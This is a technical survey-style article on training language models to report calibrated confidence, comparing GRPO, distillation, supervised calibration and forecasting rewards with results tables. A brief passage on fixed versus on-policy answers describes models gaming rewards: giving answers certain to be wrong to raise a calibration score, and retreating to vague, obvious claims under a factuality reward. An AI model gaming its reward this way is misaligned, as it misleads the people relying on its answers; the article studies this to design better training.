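GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards does less harm when the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that, in large groups, GRPO then acts like RLOO with the objective 2 arcsin √p, where p is the chance of a right answer. This objective still increases with p, so the best policy doesn't change. But the best confidence is usually between the ends of the scale, and reweighting the outcomes moves it.

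### Recorded data does not remove the fault

Reusing rollouts made almost no difference to calibration in Bereket and Leskovec's simulation. GRPO's ECE was 0.239 with either one or ten updates per batch of reports, while the other methods stayed below 0.01. They trained all of the gene models with eight updates per batch.

Dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation has its full distorting effect when the model samples new confidence reports for a recorded answer, because every report in the group shares one correctness label. RLCR should be less affected even if it kept the division, because its groups usually mix right and wrong answers, and the same standard deviation scales the rewards for both. The distortion would return mainly in groups where the answers are all right or all wrong, because the rewards there differ only through the confidence.

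Off-policy training avoids this problem if it applies a scoring rule directly to the model's probability, since there is no group to normalize. Preference pairs have a similar problem. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that, in a group of two, normalization keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. Ranking a pair of forecasts by closeness to the outcome keeps the same information and also favours extreme forecasts.

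### A teacher that has seen the answer

On-policy distillation can produce overconfidence without any reward. The model being trained, the student, writes an answer, and a teacher gives probabilities for every token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies versions in which the teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt. The extra information is a demonstration from the dataset in the version called SDFT, and a successful answer from the current batch in SDPO.

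The student's text is on-policy, but the teacher's confidence reflects information that the student won't have in deployment. Suppose the student answers the question about Australia's capital correctly 70% of the time. A teacher with "Canberra" in its prompt can justifiably report a confidence of 1.0. If the student's output ends with a confidence number, training teaches the student to report 1.0 too.

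Hints would not necessarily bias the student's confidence if they were sometimes misleading. Suppose half the hints raised the teacher's chance of success to 1.0 and the other half lowered it to 0.4. The teacher's average would be 0.7. Zhang and colleagues prove that the student's own success rate is the best prediction, by squared error, that it can make without seeing the hint. But distillation deliberately uses correct solutions as hints, so the teacher's average is too high. Zhang and colleagues also prove that informative hints make the teacher's output less varied on average, and they argue that imitating this output makes the student's probabilities more extreme.

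The prompts also suggest a more direct cause. In Zhang and colleagues' SDFT example, the demonstration ends with a confidence of 1.0, so the teacher may partly be copying that number.

### Replacing the confidence target

Their remedy, Calibration-Aware On-Policy Distillation (CaOPD), changes only the confidence number:

1. The student answers the question several times, and a checker marks the answers. Zhang and colleagues find that eight attempts are enough.
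2. The share of correct answers replaces the confidence in the student's output.
3. The same number replaces the confidence in the teacher's prompt.
4. Distillation then continues as before.

For the Australian question, a student that answers correctly in six of eight attempts would learn to report a confidence of 0.75. The teacher still receives the correct solution, so the student can learn from the teacher's reasoning.

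The table compares SDPO with and without this change, along with two reinforcement learning methods, for Qwen3-8B.

| Task | Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | GRPO | 74.5% | 0.169 | 0.184 |
| | RLCR | 65.8% | 0.143 | 0.152 |
| | SDPO | 80.6% | 0.157 | 0.177 |
| | SDPO with CaOPD | 80.3% | 0.141 | 0.134 |
| Tool use | GRPO | 65.7% | 0.304 | 0.315 |
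| | RLCR | 61.9% | 0.175 | 0.218 |
| | SDPO | 66.2% | 0.298 | 0.303 |
| | SDPO with CaOPD | 70.9% | 0.133 | 0.164 |

CaOPD improved calibration substantially on tool use and only a little on science questions, with no meaningful loss of accuracy on either. However, SDPO was about as badly calibrated as GRPO, which has no teacher. An informed teacher is therefore one cause of overconfidence, but these results don't show that it harms calibration more than ordinary reinforcement learning does.

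Distillation narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy in every setting Zhang and colleagues report, although they say it widens the gap. On science questions, SDFT raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence from 0.90 to 0.97 and its accuracy from 31% to 49%, so the gap shrank from 59 points to 48, which left most of the model's overconfidence in place.

The gap between average confidence and accuracy can also make the remedy look better than it is. When CaOPD was added to SDFT, the two were within a point of each other for Qwen3-8B on tool use, yet its ECE was 0.228. The model was still too confident in some answers and not confident enough in others, and these errors cancelled in the average. One likely reason is that the confidence target is the success rate for the question. In the Australian example, the student learns to report 0.75 after both Canberra and Sydney, even if its reasoning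 would let it tell them apart.

Off-policy training has the same problem whenever it copies confidence from someone who had more information than the model. For example, supervised fine-tuning on solutions written with an answer key, each labeled with a confidence of 1.0, would teach the same unjustified certainty. Scoring the model's own confidence reports against recorded outcomes avoids this if the dataset includes wrong answers. If a developer filters them out, every remaining outcome label is 1, so the model scores best by always reporting 1.

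Old data would also weaken the remedy, so Zhang and colleagues recompute the success rate from new answers during training. A rate measured on an earlier, weaker copy of the model would usually be too low, which would probably make the model underconfident.

### One game, one result

In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to estimate, at each play of an American football game, the probability that the team with the ball will win. When the reward was the Brier score against the game's final result, training made calibration worse. They attribute this to noise in the results and damage to the model's written reasoning.

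When the true chance is 70%, reporting 0.8 rather than 0.7 lowers the expected Brier reward by only 0.01. Single results are so noisy that it takes about 340 independent ones before the average difference is twice its standard error. Plays from the same game aren't independent, because they share one result. *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability* (Brill, Yurko and Wyner, 2025) describes such win-loss data as noisy and highly correlated, and uses simulations to show how hard it is to fit an accurate model to it.

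Singh and colleagues score each forecast against the win rate from similar situations in past games instead of the game's result. If teams in a comparable position won 140 times out of 200, the target is 0.7. A report of 0.7 then earns the full reward every time, and 0.8 always earns 0.01 less. The best report is the same as before if the win rate is accurate, but the model no longer has to average over hundreds of results to find it. The forecasts are still sampled from the current model, so the recorded data makes the reward less noisy without making the forecasts off-policy.

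The win rate has its own errors. If the 200 plays come from only 50 games, four from each, the standard error is about 6.5 percentage points instead of 3.2. Grouping different situations also introduces bias. If half of the past teams were strong, with a 90% chance of winning, and half were weak, with a 50% chance, the target is 0.7 for both, so the reward penalizes a correct forecast of 0.9 for a strong team. The final result is noisy but would reward that forecast on average. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also notes that grouping similar situations leaves some noise in the estimate. It describes a similar trade-off with prediction-market prices, which give more frequent targets than final outcomes but can include traders' mistakes.

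The second problem is that the reward for the final probability also updates the reasoning before it. If sensible reasoning leads to a 0.7 chance that a team will win and the team loses, training can make that reasoning less likely. Singh and colleagues found that the reasoning became incoherent. To fix this, they tried having the model predict without reasoning and, separately, using a gradient mask, which keeps the reward from updating the reasoning tokens. The mask preserved reasoning that supported the forecast.

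With the win-rate reward and no written reasoning, the model was as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a frontier model not trained on the task. But its Brier score only matched those of the frontier model and a simple table of estimates, so the result is useful for calibration but isn't evidence that the language model added anything. Singh and colleagues attribute the market's small remaining lead to live information that the other forecasters didn't have.

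Single outcomes can work as a reward. Ye and colleagues trained only on the final outcomes of events and improved their agent's Brier score, and Turtel, Franklin and colleagues improved calibration this way on prediction-market questions. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) also reports a better Brier score for Qwen3-32B after training on resolved events. Noise alone doesn't favour high confidence over low, and its effect shrinks as the number of independent events grows. The football result therefore shows only that single outcomes can fail in a setting where many forecasts share each result.

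Off-policy training has the same noise, because nobody can replay a game to get a second result. Sampling more forecasts from the current model doesn't help, since they are all scored against the same result. A fixed dataset can make the problem worse if training passes over it many times. *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (2026) notes that neural networks memorize noisy labels after enough passes, and that stopping early is a proven remedy. A model that had memorized past games would report probabilities near 0 or 1 for them, and might report similarly extreme probabilities for new games.

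Off-policy training can avoid the damage to reasoning by treating recorded reasoning as part of the prompt and training only the probability, which has the same effect as the gradient mask. Recorded win rates also stay valid as the model improves, unlike the success rates in CaOPD, because a team's chance of winning doesn't depend on which model is forecasting.

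## Supervised calibration, and what reinforcement learning adds

Supervised calibration trains a model's confidence towards a known target with an ordinary loss instead of a reward. It uses no group of sampled reports, so it avoids the distortion that GRPO's rescaling causes. Developers usually collect and mark the answers before training starts, which makes the training offline.

### What the model learns to report

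The methods differ in the target they use:

- A written number from repeated sampling. The model answers a question many times, a checker counts the correct answers, and the model learns to write that success rate as its confidence.
- A correct/incorrect label. The model sees an answer and learns to say "yes" if it is correct and "no" if it isn't.
- A scoring-rule loss. The developer reads a probability from the model and trains it directly with the log or Brier score.

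Training on yes/no labels is equivalent to training with the log score if the probability of "yes" is used as the confidence. For example, when that probability is 0.7 and the answer is wrong, both methods give a loss of −log 0.3, or about 1.2.

A success rate is the same for every answer to a question, so training on it can't teach a model to tell correct answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo et al., 2026) therefore averages the success rate with the correctness of the individual answer. If a model names Australia's capital correctly 70% of the time, the target is (0.7 + 1)/2 = 0.85 for each Canberra answer and (0.7 + 0)/2 = 0.35 for each Sydney answer. These targets still average 0.7. But if the model can tell the two answers apart, they would make it underconfident about Canberra, as the mixed label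 tested with CoCal would, and overconfident about Sydney.

### How a 70% claim gets a confidence of 100%

Suppose a file contains many claims that the model can't tell apart, and 70% of them are true. A developer labels the true ones "100%" and the false ones "0%", then fine-tunes the model to write the label. With enough training, the model gives "100%" a probability of 0.7 and "0%" a probability of 0.3. Those token probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but the text the user reads is not:

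| How the user gets a confidence | Report | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The model's most likely number | always 100% | 0.30 |
| One number sampled from the model | 100% for 70% of claims, 0% for the rest | 0.42 |
| The average of both numbers, weighted by their probabilities | always 70% | 0.21 |

LoVeC's SFT model, whose two most likely scores for one false sentence were 0 and 10, showed signs of this problem.

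The weighted average works only if the token probabilities are calibrated. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* tested a similar average over Qwen3-8B's confidence digits in maths, without calibration training. AUROC rose from 0.644 to 0.765, but ECE fell only from 0.472 to 0.442. The digit probabilities contained information that was missing from the written number, but the averaged confidence was still far too high.

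Targets from repeated sampling reduce the problem, because some of them are intermediate numbers, but they don't remove it. When Wang and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question, 61% of their targets were exactly 0 or 1, because the model solved many questions either every time or never. If the model can't recognize which questions those are, it again learns a mixture of two extremes.

The averaged target has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues prove that, with this target, the true success rate is still the best report for a question under any proper scoring rule. However, their supervised stage trains on the words of the report rather than on a score. A model that can't tell Canberra from Sydney would learn to write 0.85 with probability 0.7 and 0.35 with probability 0.3, so its most likely report would be 0.85 for both answers.

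### Comparisons with a correctness reward

*Know When You're Wrong* compares SFT, GRPO and DPO on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using the same questions and 1,600 training steps for each. The seven test sets cover classification, common sense, maths and trivia. For multiple-choice questions, confidence is the probability of the chosen option relative to the other options. For maths and trivia, the model answers first, and confidence is the probability it assigns to "yes" when asked whether its answer is correct.

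| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT was clearly best on both confidence measures, ECE and AUROC. GRPO and DPO both improved ECE, mostly by raising accuracy, and only DPO worsened AUROC, although the abstract describes both methods as degrading confidence.

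This is a weak test of reinforcement learning for calibration, because the GRPO reward was 1 for a correct answer or verdict and 0 otherwise. Such a reward favours certainty, as shown earlier: the best policy is always to say "no" to an answer with a 44% chance of being correct and always to say "yes" to one with a 67% chance. The GRPO model learned roughly this rule on TriviaQA, as two neighbouring groups of answers from the middle of its confidence ranking show:

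| Model | Share correct | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, fifth-lowest tenth | 44% | 0.01 |
| GRPO, sixth-lowest tenth | 67% | 0.96 |
| SFT, fifth-lowest tenth | 44% | 0.46 |
| SFT, sixth-lowest tenth | 64% | 0.64 |

GRPO produced a reasonable yes/no judge, which is what its reward encouraged. SFT on the same verdicts amounts to training with the log score, a proper scoring rule, so the two arms differ in whether they use such a rule as well as in whether they use reinforcement learning.

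The DPO arm was even less suited to calibration. For multiple-choice questions and verdicts, each pair set the right label against a random wrong one, with β = 0.05. The calculation for preference pairs shows that such a small β drives probabilities to extremes. For maths and trivia answers, the rejected output was an empty string. Training the model to prefer a correct answer to no answer teaches it to respond, but not how confident its response should be.

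The source of the training text also mattered. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 92.5% to 83.1% when SFT used the maths dataset's solutions, and rose to 94.6% when it used correct solutions that the model had written before training. Both sets are off-policy, but the second is much closer to what the model would write.

A test with document retrieval shows a practical benefit of better calibration. The model answered trivia questions from memory and looked up documents only when its confidence was below a threshold. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions for which the original model looked up documents rose only from 25% to 31%, because most of its confidences were near 0 or 1. The SFT model's share rose from 2% to 84%, so a developer could use the threshold to control how often it looked up documents. At a threshold of 0.7, the SFT model looked up documents for 58% of questions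 and got 95% of the accuracy gain from looking up all of them. SFT's advantage was smaller when the two models did a similar number of lookups. The SFT model gained 8.3 points by looking up documents for 19% of questions, while the original model gained 7.9 points with 21.5%.

A study from Amazon reached a similar result with much less training data. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, trained three Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 500 examples of either common-sense questions or content moderation. They tested each model on the dataset it was trained on and on a second dataset of the same type. These are averages over the three models and all four datasets:

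| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1% | 0.182 |
| SFT | 83.2% | 0.063 |
| GRPO | 86.0% | 0.133 |

GRPO again used a plain correctness reward. The GRPO model also reasoned before giving its decision, while the SFT model gave its decision immediately, and this difference affects both columns. Reasoning probably explains much of GRPO's higher accuracy, but it also makes the probability of the decision a poor measure of confidence, as it does for any token probability read after reasoning.

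Yaldiz and colleagues confirmed this on the untrained models. They sampled 64 outputs per question, and in 95% to nearly 100% of them the decision had a probability above 0.99. Even a better reward on sampled outputs would therefore have had almost no moderate confidences to reinforce. They then designed a version of reinforcement learning that adjusts the decision's probability directly. It lowered ECE by up to 9 points while matching GRPO's accuracy. Reinforcement learning can therefore reduce the overconfidence that the untrained models already had, which a correctness reward leaves largely in place.

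The best training method also depends on when the model's confidence is read. On mathematical reasoning, on-policy distillation gives the most useful confidence before the model starts reasoning, when it can indicate how hard the problem is. SFT gives the best signal during reasoning for deciding when to stop, and reinforcement learning gives the best signal over the completed reasoning for choosing among several answers. A distilled model's confidence is informative early in its reasoning but can later become higher on wrong answers than on right ones. ECE measured only at the final answer does not capture these differences.

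### The same labels with different optimizers

A fairer test gives both methods the same labels and a reward for honest confidence. *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* does this for the open decision model Laya. The study trained a biomedical text encoder, which assigns probabilities to listed options but doesn't generate text. It compared six objectives, using the same data, schedule and three random seeds for each.

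Laya's own recipe makes four noisy copies of each prediction, scores them with proper scoring rules, and moves the logits towards the copies that scored above average. It then adds cross-entropy, the usual supervised loss, which is the negative of the log score. The table covers the only architecture that the study trained with all six objectives. Accuracy is rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100. Log loss is the average negative log score, so lower is better. Both confidence measures were computed after temperature scaling, which divides the logits by numbers fitted to held-out labelled data.

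| Objective | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 68.3 | 0.040 | 0.510 |
| Several proper scores, direct gradient | 68.5 | 0.044 | 0.510 |
| Laya's recipe: sampled gradient and cross-entropy | 65.3 | 0.038 | 0.548 |
| Laya's sampled gradient alone | 65.5 | 0.040 | 0.543 |
| Sampled gradient without rescaling, and cross-entropy | 67.8 | 0.039 | 0.518 |
| Exact gradient of the noisy score, and cross-entropy | 68.5 | 0.037 | 0.508 |

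Laya's recipe was three points less accurate than plain cross-entropy. Its ECE was lower before temperature scaling (0.070 versus 0.093), but scaling removed that advantage. A developer could get the same calibration benefit by fitting a few temperatures after ordinary supervised training.

The study attributes most of the accuracy loss to rescaling. Laya reduces the noise during training, so the differences between the four scores shrink. Dividing by their standard deviation cancels this shrinkage, so the update grows as the noise falls. The sampled gradient was nearly four times too large at the highest noise level and about fifteen times too large at the lowest. It therefore outweighed the cross-entropy term by a factor of about 5 at first and 20 later, compared with 1.3 for a correctly scaled gradient. Removing the rescaling and leaving each copy out of its own baseline recovered 2.5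 of the 3 points lost.

The sampled gradient was also between 100 and 1,500 times noisier than the exact one. The study describes this as a secondary problem because the correctly scaled version trained nearly as well as the exact gradient. But that version also included cross-entropy, which could have stabilized training. The only arm without any supervised loss trailed cross-entropy by 2.8 points. The gradient's scale can't easily explain that gap, because the training code capped the length of every update and this arm had no second loss term to overwhelm. Noise may therefore matter more when reinforcement learning is used without a supervised loss.

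These rankings apply to the kinds of task in the training data. The order changed on three held-out tasks. For example, with the study's other architecture, Laya's recipe had the highest accuracy on those tasks and the exact gradient had the lowest.

Gan and colleagues made a similar comparison using SanSi, a language model that applies the same layers eight times before it assigns a probability to each option. Both arms began with 200 supervised steps. For the remaining 800 steps, one arm continued training on the sum of the log and Brier scores. The other sampled 32 options per question and rewarded each with its correctness minus its stated probability, which in expectation follows the Brier gradient. The results are averages over three seeds and 10,027 test questions. The last column covers questions from which the key evidence had been removed, where the model should not commit to an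 option.

| Training after step 200 | Accuracy | ECE | Firm answers without evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, log and Brier scores | 72.0% | 0.093 | 17.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.7% | 0.076 | 21.6% |

Accuracy was practically equal. Reinforcement learning had the lower ECE with every seed, which contradicts the view that it inherently causes overconfidence. It was slightly worse at detecting missing evidence, since its AUROC for separating questions with and without their evidence was 0.919, compared with 0.935.

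However, the scoring rule changed along with the optimizer, since the supervised arm included the log score and the reinforcement learning arm did not. ECE was 0.104 in a third version trained only on the log score, 0.093 with the Brier score added, and 0.076 with the Brier gradient alone. The improvement might come entirely from the scoring rule and not from sampling. A supervised arm with only the Brier score would settle this, but Gan and colleagues didn't include one.

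The difference is also small compared with the effect of averaging the probabilities from all eight passes through the layers at test time, which cut the supervised model's ECE from 0.093 to 0.044.

Gan and colleagues conclude that, after a short supervised start, a model can learn from the outcomes of its own decisions alone. This would be useful when nobody knows the right option, only whether the chosen one worked. But their model received outcomes for 32 sampled decisions on each question. A deployed system usually makes one decision per case, so it would learn from much less feedback.

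### Supervised training before reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can also start from a model that has already been calibrated with supervised learning. Wang and colleagues propose this because language models usually use only a few high values when they state their confidence. In the three models they examined, fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5, and most wrong answers also had high confidence.

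On-policy training has trouble escaping such a habit, because it can reward only the reports that the model makes. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being correct, and the model writes "90%" with probability 0.98 and "30%" with probability 0.02. The expected Brier rewards, written as negative penalties, are −0.57 for 90% and −0.21 for 30%, and the average over the model's reports is −0.563. The expected update to the logit for "30%" is

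0.02 × (−0.21 + 0.563) = 0.007.

If the model wrote each number half the time, the update would be 0.09, about thirteen times larger. When the model writes "30%" only 2% of the time, 85% of groups of eight samples wouldn't include it. By contrast, supervised training towards "30%" gives that logit an update of 1 − 0.02 = 0.98, because its update is largest when the model rarely writes the target.

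Their supervised stage, CalibSFT, works as follows:

1. The untrained model answers each question 50 times, and a checker marks the answers.
2. The average of the success rate and the answer's correctness replaces the confidence in each response.
3. The training set includes equal numbers of responses for each confidence value, so that 0 and 1 don't dominate.
4. The model learns to write the new confidence for every response, but learns the reasoning and answer only from correct ones.

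Reinforcement learning then proceeds as usual. The success rates become outdated as the model improves, but the on-policy stage can correct for this. The table shows averages for Qwen3-8B, trained on maths and tested on eight maths and eight non-maths datasets. RLCR is Damani and colleagues' on-policy method.

| Training | Maths: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
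| None | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |

On maths, the supervised stage alone had about the same ECE as RLCR. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy and ranking. The improvement in ranking was clearest on unfamiliar subjects, where CalibSFT alone had a lower AUROC than the untrained model. This agrees with Damani and colleagues' comparison, in which RLCR ranked answers on new datasets better than a supervised classifier did.

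Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with four other reinforcement learning methods. Starting from CalibSFT lowered ECE and raised AUROC for all of them, on both maths and the other datasets. Across the five methods, average ECE fell from 0.18 to 0.13 on maths and from 0.32 to 0.18 on the other datasets. The runs that started from CalibSFT had an extra training stage and 50 extra marked answers per question, so part of the gain could come from more data and computation.

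The supervised stage also made confidence follow difficulty more closely. Without it, RLCR's accuracy was 39% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only about 10% lower. CalibSFT raised the correlation between the model's accuracy and its average confidence across maths datasets from 0.77 to 0.96.

### A direct loss for confidence and a reward for answers

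Supervised and reinforcement learning can also run in the same update. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* proposes a method called CREDO, in which the model writes an answer and a short analysis of its uncertainty, followed by a slot for its confidence. Nothing is sampled from the slot to get the number. Instead, the method reads the logits of two reserved tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and computes

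c = σ(z_high − z_low),

where σ is the logistic function. If the high token's logit is 0.85 above the low token's, the confidence is 0.70. This is a differentiable readout: the confidence varies smoothly with the model's parameters, so a squared-error loss can train it directly.

The policy gradient trains the parts that have to be sampled. It rewards the answer for being correct and the analysis for leading to a confidence close to the target. Each reward affects only its own part of the text, so the model can't get a higher calibration reward by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong.

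In one run on maths with Qwen3-8B, CREDO reached 75.3% accuracy, an ECE of 0.094 and an AUROC of 0.933. RLCR averaged 68.2%, 0.159 and 0.831 over three runs. Reading RLCR's confidence as a weighted average of digits raised its AUROC to 0.852 but didn't improve its ECE, which was 0.163, so a smoother readout without the direct loss wasn't enough to match CREDO.

Unlike RLCR, CREDO also gives more weight to answers whose outcome is far from the model's confidence, such as a wrong answer given with 0.9 confidence. Without this weighting, accuracy fell to 72.1% and ECE rose to 0.122, both still better than RLCR's results. Removing the written analysis of uncertainty lowered accuracy to 70.9% but barely changed ECE, so in these single runs the analysis helped accuracy more than calibration.

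The training target is again the average of the answer's correctness and the group's success rate, which pulls the confidence towards the success rate for the question. Training on correctness alone avoids this bias but gives a noisier target. In the experiments, the averaged target gave better accuracy and Brier scores in both maths and code, while correctness alone gave a lower ECE in code.

The readout gives users a finer scale for deciding which answers to accept. On the maths tests, CREDO offered 372 usable thresholds, compared with 15 for RLCR's written confidences. But to use the readout, users need access to the model's token probabilities, or software that displays them.

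### Errors with different costs

Supervised calibration can penalize worse mistakes more heavily if the penalty depends only on the prediction and the label. Laya's ranked score, for example, applies to ordered options such as the severity of a side effect. If the true severity is 1 out of 5, putting all the probability on 2 gives a penalty of 0.25, while putting it all on 5 gives a penalty of 1. *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* used this score both in a direct loss and in a sampled reward.

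Training often doesn't need to account for how bad an error is. If acting on a wrong answer is ten times as bad as checking an answer, a user with calibrated confidences should check every answer below 0.9, since 10 × (1 − 0.9) = 1. A user who weighs errors against checking differently can choose a different threshold for the same model. Reinforcement learning has a clearer advantage when how bad an error is depends on what happens after the model acts, and no formula gives it in advance.

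| | Supervised calibration | Reinforcement learning with a calibration reward |
|---|---|---|
| Labels needed | Correctness labels or success rates for recorded answers | A checker for new answers, or recorded labels if only the confidence changes |
| Gradient noise | Noise from individual outcomes, but none from sampling the report | Noise from outcomes and from sampled reports; rare reports change slowly |
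| Effect on answers | No direct incentive to change them, though shared parameters can | Can improve them, or ruin them if the reward is badly chosen |
| Use of reasoning | Learns from fixed reasoning | Can discover reasoning that improves the answer or the confidence, but noisy outcomes can damage it |
| Errors with different costs | Can use costs that a formula gives from the prediction and label | Can also use costs that become known only after the model acts |

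## Reasons to prefer off-policy data, and the objections

Supervised learning and reinforcement learning can each use recorded or fresh answers, so choosing the data source is separate from choosing the training method. There are five arguments for using recorded answers, and each depends on premises that are true only for some tasks.

### Labels are costly and can be reused

This argument assumes that checking an answer takes much more work than generating it, and that the label stays valid when the model changes. The second assumption holds for correctness labels but not for success rates.

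Factual writing is expensive to check. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for fact-checking AI-written misinformation, estimates that two cheap models generate an article for about 0.1 cents, while an AI agent spends over 20 cents checking it. On average, web searches make up about two-thirds of the checking cost.

A realistic dataset would be about the size of the one in LoVeC, where Zhang and colleagues trained on about 5,600 questions. A sample of 50 answers contained 312 sentences, or about six each, so labelling one answer per question would take about 35,000 sentence ratings. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) samples eight answers per question for on-policy training. At that rate, one pass through LoVeC's questions would need about 280,000 ratings.

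*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured the price of three automatic fact-checkers and how often their verdicts on individual claims matched people's. The last two columns show the fact-checkers' prices multiplied by the number of answers.

| Fact-checker | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Fixed dataset (5,600 answers) | On-policy pass (44,800 answers) |
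|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore: one Wikipedia page | 70% | $0.021 | $118 | $941 |
| BAFE: Wikipedia, then one web search if needed | 89% | $0.067 | $375 | $3,002 |
| SAFE: five web searches per claim | 84% | $0.493 | $2,761 | $22,086 |

The dollar figures are rough, because prices change and longer answers cost more to check, but the eightfold ratio is the same at any price. If a specialist spent two minutes judging each sentence, the fixed dataset would take about 1,200 hours and the on-policy pass about 9,300.

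Reusing off-policy data widens the gap in how many ratings the two methods need. A developer who wants to compare five reward functions can train all five models on the same 35,000 ratings, while five on-policy runs would need 1.4 million.

However, the eightfold difference comes from sampling eight answers per question, not from on-policy training itself. A developer could sample one fresh answer per question and several confidence reports on that answer, which would take only 5,600 checks. But the next pass would need another 5,600, while the fixed dataset would need none.

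Labels take little effort to get where a program can check the answers, as in maths and much of coding. Ordinary reinforcement learning on such tasks already produces these labels, and CoCal reuses them.

Automatic fact-checking has also become fast enough for on-policy training. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, cut the time to check a long answer from two minutes to under five seconds, mainly by running the steps in parallel. For a system that checked 44,800 answers one after another, the total would fall from 62 days to less than three. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a reward that takes 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 for FActScore. (The paper calls this a 5.4-fold reduction, which doesn't match those figures.) The method first needs 20 hours to build checklists and train reward models, though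 later runs can reuse them. It therefore scores fresh answers with models trained on data prepared in advance.

Choosing a checker because each check is cheap can also be a false economy. In the table, 5,600 BAFE checks cost less than half as much as 44,800 FActScore checks, and they agree with people much more often. Suppose 90% of a certain kind of claim is true, and a checker is equally likely to misjudge true and false claims. A checker that is right 70% of the time would mark only 66% of these claims as true, and one that is right 89% of the time would mark 81%. Training on either set of labels would make the model underconfident, by 24 percentage points with the less accurate checker and 9 with the more accurate one.

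Another argument for off-policy data is computational. *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mroueh, Dupuis and colleagues, 2026) adapts GRPO to off-policy data, citing work in which off-policy PPO improved stability, sampling efficiency and memory use. These benefits would matter even if labels were free, but they concern reinforcement learning in general and not calibration.

### Fixed answers keep the reward away from the text

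If training scores only the confidence the model reports in a recorded answer, the model gains nothing by answering differently. On-policy training with one reward for the whole output lets the model raise its reward by changing its answers. At the extreme, it learns to give answers that are certain to be wrong, but it can also exploit the reward in subtler ways.

When Chen and colleagues rewarded long answers for their share of correct claims, the answers became shorter and less detailed. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes is, a model replied that he is an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. They were rewarding factuality rather than calibration, but a Brier reward has a similar weakness. It is highest for claims whose truth is certain, so a model could score higher by sticking to the obvious.

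On-policy training can limit the damage by applying each reward only to the part of the output it scores, as in Ma and colleagues' DCPO. Across five maths benchmarks, Qwen3-8B reached 60.8% accuracy with DCPO, compared with 60.4% for GRPO and 56.5% for RLCR. Without the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.258. However, Ni and colleagues found DCPO five points less accurate than plain GRPO on the same model and training questions. Separating the rewards removes the incentive to change the answers, but training on either reward still updates the same parameters.

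Recorded answers don't remove that risk either. Ma and colleagues also tested a variant they call off-policy, which had an accuracy of 56.3% and an ECE of 0.223. They conclude that off-policy training can interfere with reasoning the model has already learned, but they don't clearly define the variant. An appendix describes calibration methods that start from a finished GRPO model and train for 80 more steps on a Brier reward alone. If the variant is one of these, it differs from DCPO in its reward and order of training, so we can learn little from the result about the effect of the data's age.

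The main objection is that a model trained only to rate fixed text can't learn to leave out claims in which it has low confidence. Leaving them out can make answers more accurate. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths and found that 94.5% of claims were correct at 100 words and 90.5% at about 500. Their experiments suggest that the model runs out of facts it can recall reliably and turns to less certain ones. On-policy training can directly change which claims a model includes. When Chen and colleagues rewarded accuracy, detail and relevance together, the share of correct claims rose by an average of 23.1 percentage points on six benchmarks, and the answers contained 23% more correct facts.

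A filter can do part of this job after training. Suppose a biography contains six claims with a calibrated confidence of 0.95 and four with 0.4. On average, 7.3 of the ten claims are true. If the filter deletes every claim below 0.5, the remaining six are 95% accurate on average. But it deletes 1.6 true claims on average, and it can't replace the four doubtful claims with better ones.

Zhang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning lets a model change its content to improve calibration, but their on-policy model, trained with GRPO, barely did so. Its answers averaged 131 words with a factuality score of 0.73, compared with 134 words and 0.72 for the untrained model. The DPO model, trained on fixed text, scored 0.74 for factuality.

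### Some outcomes arrive late or happen once

On-policy training needs an outcome for each batch of answers before it can make the next update. If a model forecasts events that take 30 days to resolve, a run of 120 updates would take almost ten years.

Other outcomes can't be repeated at all. Hathidara's live agent could attempt each household task six times because the game restarts. A hospital can't treat the same patient six times from the same starting point, and a farmer can't rerun last year's growing season.

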